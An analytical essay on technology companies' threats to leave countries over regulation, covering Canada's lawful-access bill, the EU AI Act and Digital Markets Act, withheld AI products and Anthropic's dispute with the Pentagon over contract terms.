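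Moving Windscribe's headquarters wouldn't take it outside the law if it kept selling to Canadians, because the bill covers any service provided to people in Canada. The move would make the law harder to enforce, and Canada would lose jobs and tax revenue. Windscribe was therefore making the older kind of threat, to move a business, as with the chemical plant in Lindblom's town, while Signal threatened to stop serving Canadians.

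Apple, Google and Meta warned that the bill could force them to weaken or get around encryption. Apple's witness wouldn't say whether the company would leave Canada or withdraw encrypted backup, as it had in Britain, and Google's wouldn't say how Google would respond. Meta had already blocked news in Canada over the Online News Act, but this time it complained about unclear terms and the lack of any way to challenge an order. So the companies whose departure would have hurt Canada most, and which had the most Canadian business to lose, made no threat to leave.

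Members of the US Congress made a different kind of threat. On 7 May, Jim Jordan and Brian Mast, who chair the House judiciary and foreign affairs committees, wrote to the Canadian minister that a capability built for Canada "cannot be geographically limited" and would expose Americans (House Judiciary Committee, *House GOP warns Canada its new cybersecurity bill could pose privacy risks*, 2026). They warned that American companies might have to choose between weakening everyone's security and being excluded from Canada (Geist, *U.S. Congressional Leaders Warn Canadian Lawful Access Plans Harm U.S. National Security*, 2026). In July, Senator Ron Wyden went further and urged the administration to use its talks with Canada on a data-sharing agreement as leverage. Canada wants the agreement because it would let Canadian police request data directly from American companies.

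### What Parliament changed

The minister, Gary Anandasangaree, promised in late May to clarify that the bill wouldn't allow breaches of encryption, but said he would "hold steady" on keeping metadata for a year. Less than three weeks later, his party cut the maximum retention period to six months. In a session that ran past midnight, the House committee passed all of the roughly two dozen government amendments and rejected most of the opposition's, according to Unpublished's *Liberals water down police search powers bill during contentious overnight vote blitz*. The government then used its majority to limit debate, and the House passed the bill on 18 June.

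The Senate sent the bill to its national security committee in October. The committee voted on 19 amendments and passed 11, eight of which the government supported, according to *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026). The full Senate passed the bill on 3 December by 58 votes to 6. The bill is not yet law because it has gone back to the House of Commons, which must decide whether to accept the Senate's changes.

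The text of the House changes is in the SECU Committee's *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (2026).

| Provision | Original bill | After the House, June 2026 | After the Senate, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest period for keeping metadata | One year | Six months | Six months |
| Which metadata | Whatever cabinet specifies | Only categories "essential" to investigations | No further limit; senators rejected one confined to data the provider already collects |
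| Decryption | No specific clause | No duty to decrypt, unless the provider supplied the encryption and holds the means to undo it | Unchanged; senators rejected a ban on getting around encryption |
| Systemic vulnerability | A "substantial risk" of unauthorised access | A "credible risk" by international technical standards, ignoring risks only to people under a warrant | No need to meet technical standards; also covers altering data; still ignores risks only to people under a warrant |
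| General test for obligations | None | None | Must be necessary and proportionate, which the government opposed |

Some of the House amendments fixed serious faults. The original bill excused providers from creating a systemic vulnerability but elsewhere required them to obey orders unconditionally. In the amended version, the exception prevails. Cabinet can no longer use regulations to redefine terms that the act already defines. A minister's order now lasts at most two years, and the minister can allow a company to disclose it.

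The decryption clause gives Signal real protection, because Signal supplies the encryption but doesn't hold its users' keys. It is less clear whether the clause would stop the hidden account Tiwari described. A government lawyer could argue that the account receives messages like any other member's, so Signal has decrypted nothing. Signal could reply that the clause also doesn't require providers to ensure that an authorised person "is able to decrypt" messages. The definition of systemic vulnerability may not help Signal, since a hidden account aimed at one suspect could count as a risk only to a person under a warrant.

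On the last day of debate, Senator Yuen Pau Woo tried to remove this doubt with an amendment saying that the second part of the bill couldn't compel a provider to decrypt information or to circumvent or weaken any electronic protection. The Senate defeated it 49 to 13. *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026) recounts that Senator Tony Dean argued both that the amendment would erode police powers and that it was unnecessary because the bill didn't touch end-to-end encryption. If the second argument were right, the amendment wouldn't have reduced police powers. The resistance suggests that some of the bill's supporters wanted to keep the option to get around encryption, though they may only have feared that the amendment's broad wording would block other orders.

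### Whether the threats made a difference

Signal had asked for three changes if the government wouldn't withdraw the second part: explicit protection for encryption, no duty to collect metadata that a provider doesn't already collect, and approval of orders by a judge. It got only part of the first. Halving the retention period from a year to six months doesn't help a company that keeps no such records, because it would still have to build the same logging system. That concession was more useful to telephone companies, which already have the data and pay to store it.

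The refusal to exempt services that don't collect metadata was deliberate. Officials told senators that limiting retention to existing data would undermine one of the bill's main goals. Richard Burchill, an assistant commissioner of the federal police, said that metadata passes through every provider's systems, and that it "becomes problematic" when a provider says collection doesn't fit its business model. After the committee voted down the exemption, Senator Colin Deacon asked it to reconsider, but his motion failed on a 6–6 tie.

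The threats got politicians' attention. Claude DeBellefeuille, a Bloc Québécois MP, asked Tiwari what assurances would let Signal stay and to send wording for amendments immediately. A Conservative gave notice of a motion to hear from NordVPN, DuckDuckGo and Windscribe. But Signal testified the day after the committee's deadline for amendments. *No Compromise* (Geist, 2026) reports that in the Senate, Apple, Google and Windscribe appeared less than 24 hours before the committee began voting. The government also faced criticism from the Canadian Bar Association, the Chamber of Commerce, civil liberties groups and Congress, so nobody can tell how much of the June retreat was due to threats to leave.

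The government mainly replied that the companies had misunderstood the bill, which let it avoid saying whether it thought they were bluffing. The bill made this easier by leaving the hardest decisions to later regulations and orders. Even if the bill becomes law, Signal won't have to choose between complying and leaving until somebody orders it to do something it finds unacceptable. *Signal VP reminds lawmakers the secure messaging app won’t comply* (Nichols, 2026) describes Signal as ready to shut its Canadian operations if the bill becomes law "and is enforced".

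### Why Canada can afford to lose Signal

Signal's threat to leave Canada is credible. Signal is a non-profit that gives its app away, so it would lose little by leaving. Complying would harm it much more, because people choose Signal for its privacy and a weakness built for Canada could expose users everywhere. Windscribe, a VPN provider, is in a similar position, although it has paying customers. According to Geist's *Tech Exodus* (2026), it keeps no record of users' IP addresses and has answered past police requests by saying it had nothing to provide. Logging its users would remove most of their reason to pay for the service.

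The same qualities limit Signal's leverage. Far more people use WhatsApp, which has the same kind of encryption, and most Signal users could switch to it quickly. They would lose some privacy, since WhatsApp's owner, Meta, keeps more metadata than Signal does. That matters to a journalist's source or a lawyer's client, but most voters wouldn't notice.

The switch to WhatsApp would help the police, who still couldn't read the messages but could get more information about who was writing to whom. In the bargaining model, a company has leverage only if its departure causes harm that substitutes can't make up for. Signal's departure would do little harm to most Canadians and would give the police some of the metadata they wanted. Canadian officials haven't said they would like Signal to leave, but those who care mostly about investigations would have little reason to prevent it.

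There are two important exceptions. First, criminals who chose Signal for its secrecy might move to an obscure foreign app that ignores Canadian warrants, in which case the police would gain nothing. Second, officials may use Signal themselves, and even a small number of users can matter a great deal if a government depends on the app for its own work. When Signal threatened in February 2025 to leave Sweden over a proposal to make it store messages, the Swedish armed forces also opposed the proposal. They had recently told staff to use Signal for unclassified calls and messages.

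### Threats that seemed to work

BlackBerry's threat to leave Pakistan is the clearest success. In July 2015 Pakistan ordered mobile operators to shut down BlackBerry's enterprise service by the end of November. The service carried encrypted email and messages for companies and other organisations. BlackBerry said the government wanted to monitor all traffic on the service, and announced that it would leave the country rather than allow this. Pakistan extended its deadline by a month and then dropped the order. BlackBerry stayed, and said the government had accepted that the company wouldn't provide the content of customers' messages.

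Pakistan's order would have closed only BlackBerry's enterprise service. By threatening to withdraw everything, BlackBerry increased what the country would lose. The threat was believable because Pakistan was a small market and business customers elsewhere paid for the security that BlackBerry would have had to give up. BlackBerry had earlier helped India intercept messages on its consumer service but had refused to open the enterprise service, so its position in Pakistan was consistent. But most of what outsiders know about the settlement comes from BlackBerry, and they can't tell whether Pakistan got anything in return.

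The British case was less clear. The bill that became the Online Safety Act 2023 let the regulator, Ofcom, require messaging services to use approved technology to look for child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said Signal would leave the UK if the law forced it to weaken its encryption. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, said WhatsApp would refuse to comply and accept being blocked, and noted that 98% of its users lived outside the UK.

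In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom would use the power only where scanning was technically feasible. Newspapers reported this as a retreat, but the government denied that its policy had changed, and the power remained in the act. Signal and WhatsApp both stayed. The threat was much harder to ignore because WhatsApp had joined Signal in making it. Most British adults used WhatsApp, and no minister would have wanted to answer for its loss.

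Signal threatened to leave the European Union over a 2022 proposal to make services scan private messages for abuse material. Member governments repeatedly failed to agree on the proposal, and in November 2025, after Germany had opposed compulsory scanning, they settled on a version without it. Signal's threat probably wasn't decisive, because many others opposed the proposal and the German government had its own objections to searching private messages without suspicion.

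Proton, a Swiss company that sells encrypted email and a VPN, began moving infrastructure to Germany after Switzerland proposed extending its surveillance rules to such services. The government then paused the plan for an impact study. This doesn't prove that Proton caused the pause, but the move put pressure on the government by letting officials see the company starting to leave, rather than only hear a statement in committee.

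### What repeated threats do to belief

Signal has threatened to leave several democracies but hasn't left any of them. It said it would go only if a law forced it to weaken its service, and none of those governments has done that. When a government hasn't enforced its demand, officials can't tell whether the company was bluffing.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is sincere about leaving. When a government enforces its demand, a sincere company always refuses, while a bluffer refuses half the time. Four threats over laws that were never enforced leave the estimate at 50%. One refusal of an enforced demand raises it to 67%, and a second raises it to 80%.

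Tiwari said in October 2026 that Signal had refused orders from countries such as Russia and China, which then told internet providers to restrict access to it. These refusals are good evidence that Signal won't comply, though Canadian officials might expect it to behave differently towards a democracy whose courts can hear its objections.

Repetition can still weaken a threat if officials think a company benefits from making it. Windscribe and NordVPN posted their warnings on X, where a promise to defy surveillance is also good advertising for a VPN. A company that expects the bill to change anyway gives up almost nothing to get this publicity. A threat is more informative when the company has already spent money on it, as Proton did.

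Repeating its threats to leave makes it harder for Signal to back down, so the threats may become more believable over time even though Signal hasn't carried one out.

### Leaving while remaining reachable

A service can withdraw from a country and still sell to customers there. In 2022 India ordered VPN companies to keep customer information for five years, and the responsible minister told them they could leave if they didn't like the rules. ExpressVPN, NordVPN, Surfshark and others avoided keeping the records by removing their servers from India. They kept selling to Indian customers and gave them Indian internet addresses from computers in Singapore and Britain.

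The Indian government didn't get the data, but it didn't face widespread anger from customers either. When a service remains reachable, the public loses less, which reduces the pressure that might force a government to back down, but the government also gains less from winning. This can lead to a long stalemate in which officials keep a rule they can't fully enforce and the company keeps most of its customers.

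Signal may be heading for something similar in Canada. Tiwari told MPs in June that Signal would leave, but he said in October that it had never deliberately cut off a country. Canadians would lose the app only if Signal refused an order and the government then acted against it, as Russia and China did. This is a different threat from the one many Canadians probably heard. If officials never issue an order, or don't enforce one, Signal can stay without complying. Ministers have a reason to hesitate, because blocking the app would embarrass Canada by putting it alongside Russia and China. Tiwari acknowledged that a stalemate was possible but thought the bill's powers made it very unlikely.

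A government can restrict an app by ordering other companies to remove it from their stores. Apple removed Signal and WhatsApp from its Chinese app store in 2024 on government orders, and Apple and Google removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores in early 2025. Existing users can often keep an app they have installed, and Signal lets people connect through relay computers run by volunteers when a network blocks it. New users have more trouble because they need to find the app and receive a text message to register. Whether Signal stayed available in Canada would therefore depend partly on Apple and Google, which have large Canadian businesses to protect and declined to say what they would do.

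An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers would probably disappear from Canada more completely. Each answer costs it money, so it needs paying customers, and it can refuse Canadian payment cards and block Canadian internet addresses. Some people would get around this with a VPN, but a hospital or bank couldn't build its systems on access that the developer prohibits. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download, its threat to leave would be much weaker, because users could keep running their copies and would lose only future versions and support.

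## AI developers and the European Union

On 24 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company could "cease operating" in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, which the EU was still drafting. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI "of course" had no plans to leave, and it still operates there. American developers have since preferred to withhold particular products from Europe, for a few months or indefinitely, rather than leave.

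### What OpenAI objected to

The AI Act regulates AI mainly by use. It bans some uses and sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, reports that Altman feared the law would treat general-purpose models such as GPT-4 as high-risk regardless of use. Altman said OpenAI would try to comply but that there were "technical limits to what's possible". The draft law would also have required developers to disclose the copyrighted material they trained on, according to The Next Web's *Tech lords threatening to pull services should stop crying wolf* (2023).

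Altman's exit threat was weak because he spoke of being unable to comply, which left OpenAI free to decide later that it could. According to DailyAI, he had also told Reuters that he had heard the draft was "going to get pulled back", so he may not have expected to have to choose between complying and leaving.

European politicians treated OpenAI's talk of leaving the EU as a threat. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, wrote that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", as Malay Mail (2023) reported. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, also spoke of blackmail, and said that systems which couldn't meet basic requirements weren't fit for the European market. In The Decoder's (2023) view, OpenAI had never planned to leave such a large market to Google.

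OpenAI had already asked EU officials privately for most of what it wanted, in a paper it sent them in September 2022 and that Perrigo (2023) published the following June. The company argued that GPT-3 was "not a high-risk system", opposed an amendment that would have classified text and image generators as high-risk if their output could pass for human work, and asked for exceptions for minor tasks such as drafting exam questions. The text that Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment and included an exemption close to the one OpenAI had requested. It also put "foundation models", large models that other products build on, in a separate category with fewer duties.

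That text was Parliament's negotiating position. The final law followed in 2024, and Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the law's requirements for model developers.

| Issue | Before Altman spoke | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models as high-risk | Governments' draft of December 2022 applied some high-risk duties to them; Parliament's committees preferred a separate category | Separate, lighter duties |
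| Minor tasks in sensitive fields | Exemption added after OpenAI's 2022 paper | Exempt if the system doesn't materially influence a decision |
| Training data | Parliament's committees wanted a summary of copyrighted material | Summary of all training content, and a copyright policy |
| The most capable models | No special tier | Testing, risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity |

OpenAI got its main concession from Parliament's committees on 11 May, thirteen days before Altman's statement. The law became stricter afterwards on training data and the most capable models. OpenAI therefore seems to have gained little or nothing from the threat, but may have gained a good deal from ordinary lobbying.

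European companies probably had more influence on the last round of talks. In November 2023 negotiators were stuck on how far companies should regulate themselves, according to Fortune (2023). France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding duties. France had Mistral to protect, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The final law keeps the duties binding but lets developers use a code of practice to show compliance.

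### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Two months before Altman's statement, ChatGPT had gone offline in Italy. On 31 March 2023 the country's data protection authority announced an order to stop OpenAI processing Italians' personal data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting such data to train its models, told people too little about it, and did nothing to keep out children under 13. OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day. Altman said the company deferred to the Italian government but believed it was following the law.

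In April the authority listed the conditions for OpenAI's return, and access resumed on the 28th. OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice, added an age check, and given Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training. The authority had also wanted people to have a way to correct false statements about themselves. OpenAI said this was technically impossible and offered to erase the information instead, and the authority let the service reopen on that basis.

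OpenAI had little revenue to lose in Italy. When Italy's data protection authority fined it €15 million in December 2024, the company said the fine was nearly twenty times what it had earned there in the relevant period, and contested it in court. But data protection law is the same across the EU, and by mid-April 2023 the national authorities had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. If OpenAI had stayed out of Italy rather than comply, it might have had to stay out of the other 26 EU countries too. The required changes were also easy to make, because nearly all of them concerned notices, forms and settings rather than the model itself.

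DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, responded differently when the same authority questioned it in January 2025. It said that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, and the authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had no staff or assets in Italy to protect, and much of its influence came from models that anyone could download.

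### Products that arrive late or not at all

Withholding a product is a partial exit that happens before anyone in the market has it. Users lose nothing they rely on, and the company can leave Europe off the list of launch countries without announcing a threat.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Irish data regulator wanted more information |
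| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | No particular law blamed |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Data protection law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No particular law blamed |

In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its downloadable multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 3.2 that September did not grant people living in the EU or companies based there any rights to its multimodal models, though Europeans could still use other companies' products built on them. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had the same restriction and no text-only version for European developers to use instead. They could still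 use models from Mistral or from Chinese companies such as Alibaba.

Meta objected mostly to data protection law. In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked it to pause plans to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. That September Meta organised an open letter, also signed by European companies such as Spotify, warning that Europe would miss out on multimodal models unless regulators made clearer and more consistent decisions. The letter is good evidence that Meta used the withheld models as an argument. Meta began training on the posts in May 2025, after European regulators accepted that this could be lawful under certain conditions. The letter's effect is hard to isolate, because they were answering a legal question from the Irish regulator and Meta had to offer users a way to object.

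### Apple and the new Siri

The largest dispute of 2026 concerns the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the biggest technology companies to give rivals access to their platforms on equal terms. In June, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that a new version of its voice assistant wouldn't come to European iPhones and iPads that year. Stan (2026) notes that this time Apple gave no release date (*For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*).

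Siri AI can read messages and act inside other apps. Apple says EU regulators would make it give every rival assistant the same powers immediately, without the protections needed to stop hijacked software from stealing passwords or altering files. Apple had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to let rival assistants use these functions safely, and proposed launching Siri AI while introducing the intermediary over 18 months. The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Markets Act, rejected the proposal.

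According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" because nothing in the DMA prohibits new products. He described Apple's proposal as a request for an 18-month exemption. The two accounts are partly compatible. Launching Siri AI immediately while rivals gained access gradually would have given Apple a head start of up to 18 months, which the DMA is supposed to prevent. Apple may also have been right that opening everything at once was dangerous.

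Apple still planned to offer Siri AI on European Macs, where the Commission hasn't applied the DMA's access rules. This supports Apple's claim that the DMA caused the delay, since it withheld the assistant only from the devices the rules cover and from watches that depend on them. Apple may also have wanted to put pressure on the EU. *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that critics saw a deliberate strategy. Apple had a motive, since nine months earlier, in a submission to the Commission's review of the DMA, it had asked for the law's repeal or, failing that, for an independent agency to enforce it (Apple, 2025).

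The pressure hadn't worked by late summer. Apple's Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, held a video call on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*), but Siri AI remained blocked. In August the Commission was still disputing Apple's account in a published Q&A (Lefebvre, 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*).

Apple's leverage is small because Europeans can install ChatGPT or Google's Gemini on their iPhones. Withholding Siri AI also gives the Commission part of what it wants, since Apple's own assistant gets no new advantage over the others. The Commission would lose more by giving way than by holding firm, because Google could then ask for similar treatment for its Android phones.

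### The code of practice and the postponement

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A company can't avoid them by giving a model away, because free supply also counts as placing it on the market, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

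Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice, but it didn't have to leave the market, because it could try to show compliance with the AI Act in another way. OpenAI talked of leaving in 2023 but now advertises its cooperation. In its January 2026 proposals for the European economy, OpenAI (2026) describes itself as the first American developer to sign the code.

The EU did retreat on another part of the act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 (Euronews, 2025). The change became law on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. High-risk systems built into products such as machinery have until August 2028. But the amending law also bans more practices and expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

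There is little evidence that the EU postponed the high-risk rules because companies had held back products. If withholding products had forced the EU to retreat, the retreat should have been on the rules those companies complained about. Meta and Apple blamed data protection law and the DMA, and neither the Llama restrictions nor the missing Siri depended on the high-risk rules. The duties that most directly affect model developers stayed on schedule, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy.

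The delay to the AI Act has better explanations than the products missing from Europe. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the official one, which is that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before the duties took effect, and the European standards bodies were well behind schedule. More than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused the next day, but proposed a delay four months later. Meanwhile, the Trump administration was threatening tariffs over European digital rules, and the *Financial Times* reported that the Commission had discussed changes to the AI Act with it. The missing products may have added to a general fear that Europe was falling behind, but nobody has shown that they changed the decision.

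The same package contained a separate proposal to make it clearer that developers can train on personal data without asking for consent. That is much closer to what Meta wanted. If withholding products influenced the package at all, it more likely influenced this proposal.

### Why Europe is hard to leave

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European rules through the market. A company that sells software to a German hospital has to comply with those rules or give up the sale. It can't escape them by moving its headquarters, just as Windscribe can't escape the law in Canada that way.

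In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected companies to comply with the draft AI Act rather than leave the EU market, because of the market's size. They thought this particularly likely where customers would keep buying even if compliance made a product more expensive or slightly worse. Once a company has built a compliant version, it may find it cheaper to sell that version everywhere than to maintain two. Maintaining two costs the most when a rule affects an early design decision, because developers then have to run separate lines of development from near the start, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking".

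The choice can be written as a simple condition. Let E be the company's profit from Europe and F the cost of developing a compliant version. Running two versions costs a further k, while selling the compliant one everywhere loses r in profit outside Europe. The company stays if

E > F + the smaller of k and r.

In the earlier bargaining model, E is what the company loses by leaving and the right-hand side is what it loses by complying. The numbers below are invented.

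| What the rule affects | E | F | k | r | Cheapest way to comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and testing | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | One compliant version worldwide |
| Notices and settings | 10 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | A separate European version |
| The model itself | 10 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 11 | The company leaves |
| One feature of a phone | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | The company withholds the feature |

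The last row shows why companies withhold features more often than they leave a market. By withholding Siri AI, Apple gives up only the sales that depend on it, so a fairly modest compliance cost is enough to keep the feature out of the EU.

Europe has the least leverage over AI developers when a rule would require a different model. A developer can quickly change a privacy notice for one continent, but if a regulator ruled that a model had been unlawfully trained on Europeans' posts, the developer might have to retrain it without them. It would then have to pay for a second model or give everyone the retrained one, which could be worse. The Italian authority avoided this problem when it let OpenAI erase false statements instead of correcting what the model had learned. Most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models involve documentation, testing and security. The leading developers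 already do much of this work, which probably made the code of practice easier to sign.

Siegmann and Anderljung also suggested that the DMA and a related law on online platforms might do more than the AI Act to affect how large companies deploy AI in Europe, and the dispute over Siri AI supports this view so far.

### Bluffing or legal uncertainty

Regulators can point to a long list of threats that companies didn't carry out. The Next Web's opinion piece of May 2023 listed Google's threat to withdraw search from Australia, WhatsApp's in Britain and several by Meta in Europe, and dared one of the companies to follow through. Meta did so in Canada that August by blocking news. No large AI developer has left the EU, and most of the products in the table of delays arrived within a year without any change in the law they were waiting on, so compliance was evidently possible.

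The companies reply that compliance takes time when nobody can tell them in advance what will satisfy the regulator. Regnier compared the DMA to a speed limit, which a police officer wouldn't waive for a driver. Markeviciute (2026), in *The EU’s Digital Markets Act*, objects that a speed limit is a fixed number, while the Commission judges each company's proposals as they come, and many of the companies complain of "moving goalposts". The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide sales. Apple's sales were about $416 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even a 1% chance of the maximum fine is an expected cost of about $400 million. The Commission's fines have been far below the maximum, including the €500 million it fined Apple in April 2025, but a cautious legal department could reasonably hold back a feature that earns less than the risk might cost.

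The EU partly conceded this argument when it postponed the high-risk rules because the standards weren't ready. European users are also worse off while they wait, whatever the company's motive. Their dependence on American models creates a separate risk, because the US government could cut off access without any decision by the developers.

A company may withhold a product from the EU because it is unsure what the law requires or because it wants to put pressure on regulators, but clearer rules should affect the two cases differently. If the Commission specified exactly what access Apple must give rival assistants, and Apple could provide it safely but still kept Siri AI off European iPhones, legal uncertainty would no longer explain the delay.

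## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused in February 2026 and continued selling to its other customers. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic and signed with OpenAI within hours, but it took another seven months to stop using Claude.

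### Google and Project Maven

Eight years before Anthropic's refusal, Google declined to renew a Pentagon contract. It had supplied some of the software for Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage with AI. In the spring of 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to pull out, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew and then pledged not to use AI in weapons. *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) attributes the decision not to renew to the protest.

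Google wasn't trying to change what the military did, so it left without making a threat, and the work continued. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and police forces, took over much of it and built the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to sort intelligence and identify targets. Google deleted its pledge from its published principles in February 2025. In explaining the change, two executives said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. By the time of Anthropic's dispute, Google no longer had a public promise that would have stopped it from taking Anthropic's place.

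### From the contract to the designation

Claude was in use on the military's classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven software, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic its own contract, worth up to $200 million, and made similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

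In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an all-lawful-uses clause in its AI contracts. Such a clause lets the military use a model for any lawful purpose, regardless of the limits the supplier would prefer. Anthropic wanted to keep its two exclusions, and the talks stalled. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials warned that they might cancel the contract, declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to override its objections. They gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February.

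Anthropic refused the demand a day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company could not "in good conscience accede" to it. The Pentagon had offered new wording as a compromise, but Anthropic said this wording came with "legalese" that would let the military ignore the safeguards whenever it liked.

On the 27th President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Such a designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it bars the product from defence systems and contractors' defence work. Hegseth claimed a much wider effect. He posted that no company that did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Axios' *Anthropic vs.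 White House puts $60 billion at risk* points out that, taken literally, this would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive.

The formal notice, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. Anthropic read the designation as covering Claude only when customers used it as a direct part of their defence contracts, so a contractor could still use Claude in its other business (Amodei, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, 2026). A senior defence official confirmed the designation on 5 March and said it took effect immediately, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic went to court over the designation.

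### What the two sides disagreed about

The Pentagon said it wanted neither of the uses Anthropic had excluded. Its spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He objected to letting any company "dictate the terms" of operational decisions.

This position is defensible. Voters can remove a president and Congress can investigate a defence secretary, but neither voters nor Congress chose Amodei. Exclusions also need interpretation. Suppose an analyst uses Claude to search millions of phone records for a foreign agent's American contacts. If nobody has settled whether that counts as mass surveillance, a company's lawyers may end up deciding during an operation. The problem grows if every supplier has its own list of exclusions.

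Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. As far as he knew, the two exclusions had never held up the military's use of Claude.

The Pentagon may have had a reason to refuse to rule out the two uses in a contract, since the law permits more than Parnell's statement suggests. Amodei noted that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, for millions of people at once. The Pentagon has bought and analysed such data for years, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). An all-lawful-uses clause would therefore allow some of what Anthropic meant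 by mass surveillance, even if the military obeyed the law.

The rules on weapons are also easy to change. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can revise it on its own. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon may well have had no plans for either use, but Anthropic wanted protection in case that changed.

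Amodei also objected that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without a human. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who ran Project Maven during the protest at Google, agreed. He called Anthropic's exclusions reasonable and said he had more sympathy for them than for Google's position in 2018.

### A refusal without a threat to cut supply

Anthropic's refusal was a weak form of exit threat. The company made clear it would rather lose the Pentagon as a customer than accept the clause, but it didn't threaten to withdraw Claude. It was the Pentagon that threatened to end the relationship. Amodei wrote that he strongly preferred to continue, and that if the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, the company would help it move to another provider without disrupting military operations. He repeated the offer after the designation, promising to provide the models "at nominal cost",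 with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the change took.

Officials had good reason to believe the refusal. Anthropic's annualised revenue was roughly $14 billion in February, according to Particle News, so even the full value of the contract was about 1.4% of a year's sales. Google had given up a similar share when it left Chinese search. Accepting the clause could have hurt Anthropic more, because many of its researchers had joined a company that promised to be careful with AI. Anthropic refused even though it knew about the threatened punishment, which was far larger than the loss of the contract.

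Anthropic had also given up money on principle before. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies under Chinese control, wherever they were based. Amodei says cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost Anthropic "several hundred million dollars" in revenue, which is probably more than the Pentagon contract was worth. Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown. The decision was good evidence that the company would accept losses, but officials could infer little from it about whether Anthropic would defy Washington, since it fitted American policy towards China.

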